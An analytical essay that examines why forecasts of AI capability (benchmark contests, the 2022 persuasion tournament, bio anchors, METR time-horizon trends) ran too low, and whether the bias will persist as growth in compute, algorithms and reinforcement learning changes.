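# Will the conditions that made AI forecasts too low persist?

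## What did forecasters underpredict, and what would make the error stop?

From about 2021, most forecasts of AI progress were too low. These forecasts are dated predictions of what AI systems will be able to do, precise enough to check later. A forecaster might estimate the best score that any system will reach on a standard test (a benchmark) by the end of June, or the chance that a machine performs at gold-medal level in a mathematics olympiad before 2030. Such estimates matter to anyone deciding how many data centres to build or how soon to regulate AI.

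An underprediction is a forecast that turns out too low, or a predicted date that turns out too late. The forecast bias of a set of predictions is their average error with the sign kept, so it is near zero when a forecaster is too high about as often as too low, and by similar amounts, even if individual guesses are far off. Whether AI forecasts will still be too low depends partly on what forecasters assume, so it is a separate question from whether AI progress will slow, though people tend to confuse the two.

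### The record

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, opened a forecasting contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Entrants gave probability distributions for the best AI score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. Two of them, MATH and MMLU, attracted most of the later attention. MATH is a set of free-response problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU is a set of multiple-choice exam questions ranging from high school to postgraduate level.

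The best system in August 2021 solved 6.9% of MATH problems. The forecasters' central estimate for June 2022 was 12.7%, and the outcome was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the outcome was about 68%. Both results lay in the far tails of their distributions. They had expected MATH scores to pass 50% only in 2025, and Steinhardt, whose group had built the dataset, had thought even that forecast surprisingly bold. On the other two benchmarks, video recognition improved somewhat faster than expected, while the ability to classify images altered to fool the system improved somewhat more slowly.

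There are reasons to be cautious about the size of the MATH miss. Google released the 50.3% result on the day the question closed, so the first-year error would have looked quite different a day earlier. Hypermind's interface also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter. But Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good track record, for a MATH forecast without that limit. Its forecast for 2026, four years later, put 50.3% at about the 75th percentile.

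Underprediction is common in the record but not universal. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own July 2022 forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU, both fairly close to his median. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again predicted too low a score on MMLU. A July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus had found weak evidence that the community expected slightly more progress than occurred.

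The largest test came from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which brought together 169 people. Some were domain experts and some were superforecasters, meaning people with a proven record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. By mid-2025 the organisers could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability that each group had assigned to what then happened on four AI questions. (QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long passages. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.)

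| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Events given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single one happening doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. All four events happening is stronger evidence against the forecasters. If the outcomes had been independent, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 500 by the experts' forecasts and about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters'. But they were clearly not independent. The same general improvement in language models contributed to all four, so it may be fairer to say that forecasters made one large error that affected all four forecasts.

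The same participants expected too much of green technology, so general pessimism about technology doesn't explain their low AI forecasts. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Plants that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared the participants with a simple rule that extends the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat the rule over all 38 questions, partly because many questions concerned things that change slowly, which such a rule predicts well.

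### What pushes capability up

Four inputs account for most of the growth in what AI systems can do. The first is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model, which rises when companies buy more or better chips. The second is algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less compute to reach the same performance, so a better training method has much the same effect as more compute. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. For example, if a developer uses four times as much compute and methods that are three times as efficient, effective compute grows twelvefold. Scaling laws are fitted formulas that relate a model's performance to compute, model size or data.

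Data matters because in pre-training, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. More compute is of limited use without enough good text to train on. The last driver is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and receives a reward for good results, usually ones that a program can check. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics because results there can be checked this way, and it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. Developers can also increase inference compute, the computing power a trained model uses each time it works on a problem.

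### Measuring progress in hours of human work

Percentage scores make growth hard to study because they stop at 100, and models may reach the top of a good benchmark within a year or two. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures a model's time horizon, which has no such ceiling. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model completes at a stated success rate, normally 50%.

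Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person seconds (which of these four files is a shell script?), while a longer one takes eight hours and requires rewriting a trading simulation to run many times faster on a graphics chip. Skilled professionals made more than 800 timed attempts, 2,529 hours in all, and the successful ones set the human time for most tasks. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. Finally the researchers fitted a curve for each model:

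p = σ(β × (log H − log t))

Here p is the chance that the model succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that equals one half at zero. The fit estimates β and H. β sets how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. H is the time horizon, the task length at which p is 50%, because the bracket is zero when t equals H.

The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. Over that period it doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Kwa and colleagues also computed horizons at 80% success, which were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same pace.

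A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. It does not mean that the model can do whatever a person can do in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and that the human times are closer to those of a new hire than of someone who already knows the project. Most paid work is messier, and models do worse on messier tasks.

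For forecasting, the doubling time matters more than the level, and it depends on the starting year. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which enlarged the set to 228 tasks, put the doubling time at 196 days from 2019 onward, 131 days from 2023 and 89 days from 2024. A forecaster in early 2026 could therefore defend any of the three. The newest models became too capable for that set of tasks, on which METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the latest models now manage tasks of about a human work week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. The progress was uneven, however. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design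 new AI evaluations, which takes judgment, its staff considered none of the results useful.

These doubling times seem reasonably reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while treating the human times as uncertain, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could still shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) does not dispute the exponential trend, but it finds that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A period of rapid doubling may partly reflect a range where longer tasks are not much harder,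 so equal doublings do not always mean equal gains in ability.

### The argument under test, and the arithmetic behind it

There is a natural argument that the bias will fade. Forecasts were too low because the drivers of AI progress grew faster than forecasters allowed for. They cannot keep growing that fast, because spending has financial limits, the supply of text is finite, and RL may have delivered its easiest gains already. Capability growth will therefore slow, and the bias should shrink toward zero.

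Even if every premise in that argument is true, the conclusion does not follow. The premises concern how fast AI improves, whereas the conclusion concerns the gap between how fast it improves and how fast forecasters think it will. A little algebra makes this plain. Suppose that capability, measured by something like the time horizon, grows exponentially at an actual rate g_a per year, and that a forecaster who knows today's level correctly assumes a rate g_f. After h years today's level has been multiplied by e^(g_a × h) in reality and by e^(g_f × h) in the forecast. Dividing one by the other and taking the natural logarithm gives

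log(outcome ÷ forecast) = (g_a − g_f) × h

A positive result is an underprediction, and a negative one means that the forecast was too high.

If a forecaster assumes that time horizons double every seven months but they actually double every four, the outcome after a year will be about 2.4 times the forecast. The forecaster expects 12/7, or about 1.7, doublings, which would multiply the horizon by 3.3, but three doublings occur, which multiply it by 8. Starting from a horizon of 5 hours, the forecast would be about 16 hours and the outcome 40. If nobody revises the forecast, the ratio of outcome to forecast reaches about 6 after two years and 14 after three. The forecast dates are also too late. A 64-fold increase requires six doublings, which take 24 months instead of the expected 42.

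The rates can differ in either direction, and they can coincide at any speed:

| Doubling time the forecaster assumes | Actual doubling time | Outcome ÷ forecast after one year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 4 months | 2.4 |
| 7 months | 6 months | 1.2 |
| 7 months | 7 months | 1.0 |
| 4 months | 4 months | 1.0 |
| 4 months | 7 months | 0.4 |
| 12 months | 7 months | 1.6 |

The error ends when the assumed growth rate matches the actual one, whether that rate is fast or slow. If doubling times lengthen from four months to six, growth slows by a third, but a one-year forecast that assumes seven months will still be about a fifth too low. If they lengthen to seven months, that forecast will be right, and one updated to assume four months will be far too high. A forecaster who expects a slowdown and assumes a doubling time of a year will underpredict in both cases, even though growth has slowed.

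The formula is an identity, so we cannot use it to predict which of these cases lies ahead. If growth speeds up or slows down, g_a and g_f are averages over the period. A forecaster who starts from an out-of-date level has an additional error from the first day, whatever growth rate they assume. Percentage scores such as those on MATH do not grow exponentially for long, so for them the formula is a guide only to the sign of the error, not its size. A forecaster who resets to the true level every January but keeps the wrong growth rate will miss by the same factor every year, but the misses will not compound.

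Some recent forecasts have been too low and others too high. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, based a January 2026 forecast on roughly the old doubling rate and within weeks judged the forecast much too conservative. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen a good case for very fast progress in 2025, but growth was only somewhat above its historical rate.

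## Why were the forecasts too low?

A forecast of AI progress can be too low for at least three reasons. The forecaster may underestimate how fast the drivers of progress will grow, for instance by assuming that spending on training will level off. They may get the drivers right but underestimate how much capability that growth will produce. Or they may pick a late date because the task seems hard, without extrapolating at all. Slower growth in compute would remove only some of these errors.

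### How fast the drivers would grow

Ajeya Cotra, whose January 2026 forecast also proved too low, had detailed her assumptions about the drivers in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, written at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The report estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. She started with how much compute this training would take with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she took a weighted average of several guesses from biology, such as the computation a human brain performs in a lifetime or all animal brains performed over evolution. She then projected the effective compute of the largest training run from growth in spending, chip performance per dollar and algorithmic efficiency. The forecast date is when the projection reaches the amount required, and her median was about 2050.

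The date is very sensitive to the growth rate. If the requirement is N orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the largest run so far, and effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then

years to wait = N ÷ log₁₀(g)

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective by Scott Alexander on his blog Astral Codex Ten, puts the distance from 2020 at about twelve orders of magnitude, which would take 30 years at growth of 2.5 times a year and 11 years at 12 times a year.

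Tom Davidson's 2023 model added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development. It measures capability by the share of tasks, weighted by economic value, that AI could do. In the central estimate, effective compute must grow 100-fold for AI to go from 1% to 20% of tasks, and a further 10,000-fold to go from 20% to 100%. The original version predicted full automation around 2040.

It is too early to check either date, but the growth rates behind them can be checked. John Crox's *Takeoff speeds update* (2025) compared Davidson's rates with measurements by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. The table adds Cotra's rates and newer measurements from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Each figure is the factor by which a quantity grows in a year.

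| | Cotra, from 2025 on | Davidson | Measured, as of 2025 | Measured, as of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.3 | barely above 1 | 1.35–1.6 | 1.5 |
| Training compute | 1.9 | 1.9 | 4–5 | 5 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3 | 1.3 | 3 | – |
| Effective compute | 2.5 | 2.5 | 12 | – |

A forecaster who assumes 2.5 when the true figure is 12 will be too low by a factor of about 110 after three years.

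Alexander attributes most of the error to the forecasts of algorithmic efficiency and thinks Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and chip prices. He seems right about Cotra's spending forecast, which looks poor in the table only because her figure of 1.4 applies from 2025 onward. Until then, she expected spending on the largest training run to double every six months and reach $1 billion. Crox cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost $400 million to train, so up to that point her forecast was if anything too high. Davidson's rates, however, were too low for both spending and algorithms.

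Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study. Hernandez and Brown had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra lengthened the halving time to about two and a half years because she expected slower progress on a broad ability than on a narrow benchmark that researchers could target directly. She also wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other. But even without her adjustment, the study implies that efficiency grew only 1.7-fold a year. According to Astral Codex Ten, later research found that measured progress varies about tenfold between easy and hard tasks, and AlexNet's task had become an easy one.

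The measured factor of 3 is uncertain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between 3 and 4 times a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match a capability level some model has already reached falls by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. If the higher figures are right, the forecasters' error was larger than the table shows.

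A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggested a less flattering explanation, that social pressure had more or less fixed the conclusion in advance. If Cotra had used a higher figure for algorithmic progress, the commenter argued, she would have adjusted something else to keep the date respectable. Alexander replied that there was only one suitable study at the time, which left little room for adjustment. The commenter pointed out that when Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022, the several reasons she gave did not include a higher rate of algorithmic progress. This shows that she had room to reach an earlier date, but not that social pressure had kept her from it.

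### What the tournament's participants assumed

Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament expected much slower growth than Cotra did. Rose Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, compared their forecasts with Epoch AI's 2023 estimates.

| | Superforecasters | Experts | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the largest training run | $35 million (2024) | $60 million (2024) | $60 million (2023) |
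| Yearly growth in spending | 6–11% | 6–20% | 34–91% |
| Yearly growth factor for algorithms | 1.2–1.6 | 1.4–1.7 | 1.6–4.5 |

The ranges are not strictly comparable, because the participants' forecast of spending growth covers 2024 to 2050, when some slowdown is likely, and their question about algorithms concerned image classification. But their near-term forecasts were also far too low. Both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million, as Cotra and Kelsey Piper noted in their newsletter Planned Obsolescence in 2023. If the estimate for GPT-4.5 is right, a single run had cost more than twice the top of that range five years early. The experts' initial forecasts were much higher, but they lowered them after discussion with the other participants.

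Their written rationales suggest why. One team thought that training costs had been "stuck in the $10M figure for the last few years". Others cited cost-cutting at Meta and Google, or a shortage of text that would keep GPT-4 from being much larger than earlier models. Several expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce what companies spent, but companies used the savings to train larger models and also spent more. Hadshar quotes a rationale on chip prices according to which five of a team's eight forecasters had used faulty data. Many had relied on an outdated Wikipedia article, so they predicted prices for 2024 that were worse than those chipmakers had already achieved.

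Most of these are arguments that growth was about to slow. They were reasonable arguments in 2022, and people make similar ones today.

### What the compute would buy

Crox also changed Davidson's estimate of how much effective compute full automation requires, so we can compare the two kinds of error within one model. With Epoch AI's growth rates alone, the date moves from 2040 to late 2034. With the new requirement alone, it moves to 2032, and with both it moves to late 2028. The error in the compute requirement therefore mattered at least as much as the error in compute growth. The new requirement is about 5,000 times lower because Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. That figure is a guess, as Crox more or less admits, and the reliability of the comparison depends on it.

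The MATH benchmark of competition problems is a firmer example because the result is known. Its creators reported in 2021 that accuracy was rising very slowly with model size, and concluded that substantial progress would take better algorithms, not just scale. Anyone who extended that trend would have forecast a low score, even if they had known exactly how much compute would be available. In January 2022, five months after the Hypermind forecasts, Google researchers published chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers. Google set its June 2022 record using this method, together with extra training on mathematical text and a vote among many attempted solutions.

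A commenter on Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) argued that the records on MATH and on the exam benchmark MMLU came from massive compute combined with simple and mostly unoriginal techniques, rather than from new methods. This may well be true, but forecasters can still fail to anticipate a simple technique. The MATH paper was right that scale alone was not enough, but forecasters did not allow for how soon and how easily someone would find the other techniques needed.

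Reasoning models, which use reinforcement learning and much more inference compute, had a similar effect from September 2024. According to Epoch AI, the top score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen 14 points a year since these models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that Cotra's model failed here. GPT-5 probably used less than ten times the training compute of GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times more than the last, so much of the recent speed-up came from something the model did not track. Alexander thinks the effect is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. He is probably right about the date of transformative AI, since the error in algorithmic efficiency had been in the model since 2020, but missing a doubling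 in the rate of progress is a large error in a forecast one or two years ahead.

### Judging by how hard the task seems

Some forecasts aren't based on the drivers. In mid-2022 the research group AI Impacts asked machine-learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The researchers expected AI to take years to write an essay for a high-school history class, or to beat an expert at answering factual questions whose answers are easy to look up. Planned Obsolescence reports that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did both within months. Such milestones have no series of past scores to extrapolate, so the respondents probably relied mainly on how hard the tasks seemed.

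The tournament allows a more direct test. Hadshar put the participants' own forecasts of the drivers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which resembles Cotra's but estimates the compute requirement from scaling laws. Transformative AI is counted here as having arrived when world output in a year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of this by 2070, but the superforecasters gave 3.75% when the organisers asked them directly. With the experts' inputs, the model gives 65%, compared with their direct forecast of 16%.

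The model already uses the participants' low growth rates, so those rates cannot explain the gap. Some participants may have doubted that compute increases capability as reliably as it does in the model, or that even very capable AI would make the economy grow so fast. Whatever the reason, their answers did not follow from their views on spending and algorithms, so better data on those would have changed their answers less than one might hope.

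### Were they pessimistic about technology in general?

The answers to the Forecasting Research Institute's climate questions are evidence against this, since the same people were too optimistic about green hydrogen and direct air capture. Experts were the more optimistic group about both AI and green technology. This made them more accurate on AI benchmarks but less accurate on hydrogen and direct air capture, so a general shift towards optimism would not have fixed the participants' forecasts. Two climate technologies are a small sample, but AI forecasts have also been wrong in both directions. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, researchers expected language abilities to arrive later than they did, and expected faster progress in robotics and game-playing than occurred.

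### What slower compute growth would change

Suppose someone still uses Davidson's rates, with training compute growing by a factor of 1.9 a year and algorithmic efficiency by 1.3. If actual compute growth fell from a factor of 5 a year to 1.9 while algorithms kept improving threefold, effective compute would grow by a factor of 5.7 a year, and the forecast would still be too low because it assumes 2.5. Training compute would have to shrink by about a sixth every year for the error to disappear at that rate of algorithmic improvement.

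This changes if algorithmic progress depends on compute, since researchers need chips to test new ideas. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes this assumption, which it calls contestable, so in its model a slowdown in compute also slows algorithmic progress. If the assumption holds, slower compute growth could remove most of the error from underestimating the drivers.

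Errors about how much capability a given amount of compute produces would be more persistent. Chain-of-thought prompting depended more on a new idea than on extra compute. Someone could find another such method in a year when compute barely grew, though it might take longer with fewer experiments.

Forecasts based on how hard a task seems include no assumption about compute, so a slowdown would make them accurate only if progress happened to fall to the pace they imply. That implied pace can change quickly as people's sense of difficulty changes. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter once thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away, but by 2023, as Planned Obsolescence reports, he was comparing AI to an oncoming tsunami. People whose sense of difficulty has shifted that far could just as easily make their next forecast too high.

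## Can forecasters who extrapolate known trends still be surprised?

A forecaster can avoid much of this trouble by extending a measured trend in capability itself, such as a benchmark score or a time horizon. This doesn't require estimating spending or algorithmic progress, or judging how hard a task seems. By the end of 2024, forecasters had several years of such trends to use, and forecasts for 2025 were far better than Hypermind's had been for 2022.

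### How close the 2025 forecasts came

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest ran a survey in which 421 people predicted what AI would achieve by the end of 2025, including the best score on each of five benchmarks. Epoch AI, which helped analyse the results, describes the respondents as fairly junior and inclined to expect rapid progress. Half of them thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

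| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software issues in Python | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple computer-use tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |

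(On RE-Bench, 0 means no improvement on the starting code and 1 matches a strong human solution.)

The forecasts for the four percentage scores were on average between six and seven points too low, so some bias remained. But even on Cybench, the worst miss, the median forecaster anticipated 57% of the actual improvement. In the first year of the Hypermind contest, the equivalent figure for MATH was 13%.

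The FrontierMath forecast was partly lucky, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. o3, an early reasoning model, raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual score before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. The OSWorld result is also hard to interpret, because its maintainers changed most of the tasks in July 2025.

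Some of those who explained their low Cybench forecasts had not extrapolated, but had assumed the benchmark would be hard. Others expected AI companies to avoid reporting high scores on a test of hacking. On SWE-bench Verified, some expected scores to approach 90% because benchmark scores often near the maximum soon after they start rising, but scores reached only 81%.

Respondents could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. Averaged over the five benchmarks, 81% of these ranges contained the answer. For AI companies' revenue, only 58% did.

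Revenue was the survey's largest miss. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the outcome was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold, so even tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

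### A forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra came third in that survey. She found in Planned Obsolescence that her 2025 forecasts had been too high on almost every benchmark. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest 50% time horizon METR had reported by 31 December would be 24 hours. She gave a one-in-five chance each to it being below 15 hours and above about 40 hours.

Cotra made the forecast by extrapolating the trend and adjusting the result slightly. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon at the time, 4 hours 49 minutes. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, so another year at that pace would give somewhat under 20 hours. Cotra raised this to 24 hours because growth might have sped up recently.

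Within weeks METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. Cotra did not take the number literally, because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But the results on individual tasks were harder to dismiss. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence that METR had 19 software tasks it thought would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time. She thought AI was unlikely to still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. Her new guess was a horizon of over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it.

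Faisal relays a report that the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added some far longer tasks, put the time horizons of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models at about a human work week. If that means 40 hours, Cotra's January forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7, though the outcome is close to her 80th percentile. Her March guess now looks too high, because going from 40 hours to 100 would take almost five months at the reported doubling time of 3.6 months. But "about a work week" is imprecise, and METR could still report a longer horizon before the year ends.

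### What happens when the slope changes

On a logarithmic scale steady exponential growth is a straight line, and extrapolating means extending the line. Suppose a forecaster has the growth rate g exactly right, but at some later time s the true rate changes to g′. For any date h after the change, the earlier formula for the error becomes

log(outcome ÷ forecast) = J + (g′ − g) × (h − s)

where J is any one-off jump at the time of the change. The forecast is perfect until s and then gets steadily worse, however well the line fitted the past.

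A trend fitted to past data adjusts slowly when growth speeds up. Suppose time horizons double every seven months for three years and then every four months for a year. A straight line fitted on a log scale to evenly spaced measurements from all four years gives a doubling time of 6.3 months, even if every measurement is exact. A forecaster who starts from the true current level and uses that rate will predict 3.8-fold growth over the next year, but horizons will grow eightfold if the new pace holds.

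Fitting the line to only the last year would solve the problem in this example, but real measurements are few and noisy. According to *metr time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post from February 2026, METR based its early suggestion of faster growth since 2024 on six data points.

Forecasters can also expect a change that doesn't come. Greenblatt thought much larger RL training runs might push the time horizon to eight hours by August 2025, but GPT-5, which OpenAI released that month, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Forecasters who revise their growth rate after every impressive model will often predict too much progress, but if they wait for clear evidence, their forecasts will be too low for a year or more after each real change.

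### Testing for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for a change of slope in four measures of capability: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale), an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code.

The researchers fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models, and a third was a line that could bend once, at whatever date fitted best. The other five curved smoothly upwards: a line with an added logarithmic term, a quadratic, a power law, an exponential and a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a finite date.

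A flexible curve can match past data closely and still predict badly, so the researchers compared the curves by expanding-window validation. They fitted each curve only to data up to a certain date, used it to predict later results and recorded the errors. Then they added the next observation and repeated this. Their main criterion was the typical error on results up to six months ahead. They also checked whether the best-performing curve changed when they dropped individual observations, and they prepared the data in four ways, which did not alter the main conclusions.

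Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration compared with a single straight line from 2023 onward. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models started with a jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Epoch AI notes that heavier use of RL and more inference compute arrived at about the same time, so the test cannot separate their effects.

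A single straight line did best on WeirdML V2. Models there get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, a setting that developers have not focused on in RL training. The data included only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did accelerate mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers.

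This is good evidence that the slope changed, but it would not have helped anyone forecast the change. The best fit depends on separating reasoning models from other models, which forecasters could not have done before the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. Several smooth curves also fit well, and they imply different future growth. If the two-line fit is right, growth continues at its new, steady rate, whereas an exponential curve on a logarithmic scale means that the doubling time keeps shrinking.

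So far, the steady version seems to fit the time-horizon data better. *metr time horizons now 10x year* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months, close to the 3.6 months reported in November. Cotra's January forecast may therefore have been too low because she gave a lot of weight to the older, slower trend, even if progress did not accelerate further during 2026.

However, there is some evidence of another change. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined progress inside the company. Mowshowitz's summary, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), reports that capabilities there have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the 19 months before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't judge the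 estimate for themselves.

### The choice of tasks and years

Two weeks after Cotra's January forecast, METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which revised the trend by changing the set of tasks. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. When METR measured 14 models again, the estimated horizons tended to fall for older models and rise for newer ones. Two versions of GPT-4 lost 35% and 57% of their estimated horizons, while GPT-5 gained 55% and Claude Opus 4.5 gained 11%. These changes made the trend line steeper, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

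METR also switched testing software, but found that this accounted for little of the change. It thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for selecting them. The new doubling time is within the old confidence interval, and METR considers the new set of tasks an improvement. The long tasks remain a weak point, because METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and used estimates for the rest.

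The number of tasks matters as well as their difficulty. *How to game the METR plot* points out that frontier models' horizons in 2025 were between one and four hours, and that the original set had just 14 tasks in that range. A few unusual tasks there could noticeably change the estimate for a new model.

Forecasters must also choose which years to include. The table below extends each of METR's trends by a year from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon, which was 4.8 hours on the original tasks and 5.3 hours on the revised ones.

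| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time, original tasks | Horizon after a year | Doubling time, revised tasks | Horizon after a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 18 hours | 196 days | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 165 days | 22 hours | 131 days | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 49 hours | 89 days | 93 hours |

These forecasts differ by a factor of five. The November figure of about 40 hours came eleven months after METR published its estimate for Opus 4.5. It is close to what the 2024 trend on the original tasks implies for that date, but nobody could have known in advance to choose that trend. A forecast based on the same years but the better set of tasks would have been much too high.

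Longer forecasts share this sensitivity. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI company with such a system would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The switch to Time Horizon 1.1 was one of several reasons for the earlier date.

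Part of the steeper trend may come from the range between 2 and 30 minutes, where Nguyen and Fithian found that longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. On the revised tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached an hour in early 2025. The best models therefore crossed this range around the time growth appeared to speed up. This does not explain the growth since then, from one hour to about forty.

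Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way a thermometer does, so nobody can establish that capability in general is growing exponentially. This seems right, but it matters less to someone who only wants to predict next year's score, because they need the trend in the score to continue, however much capability each point represents.

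### When a benchmark runs out

A trend is of little use once models can do nearly every task in the test. METR issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours on 8 May 2026, when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The updated tasks came out in November, so for half a year METR's published measurements could not reliably show whether the horizon had passed Cotra's 24 hours.

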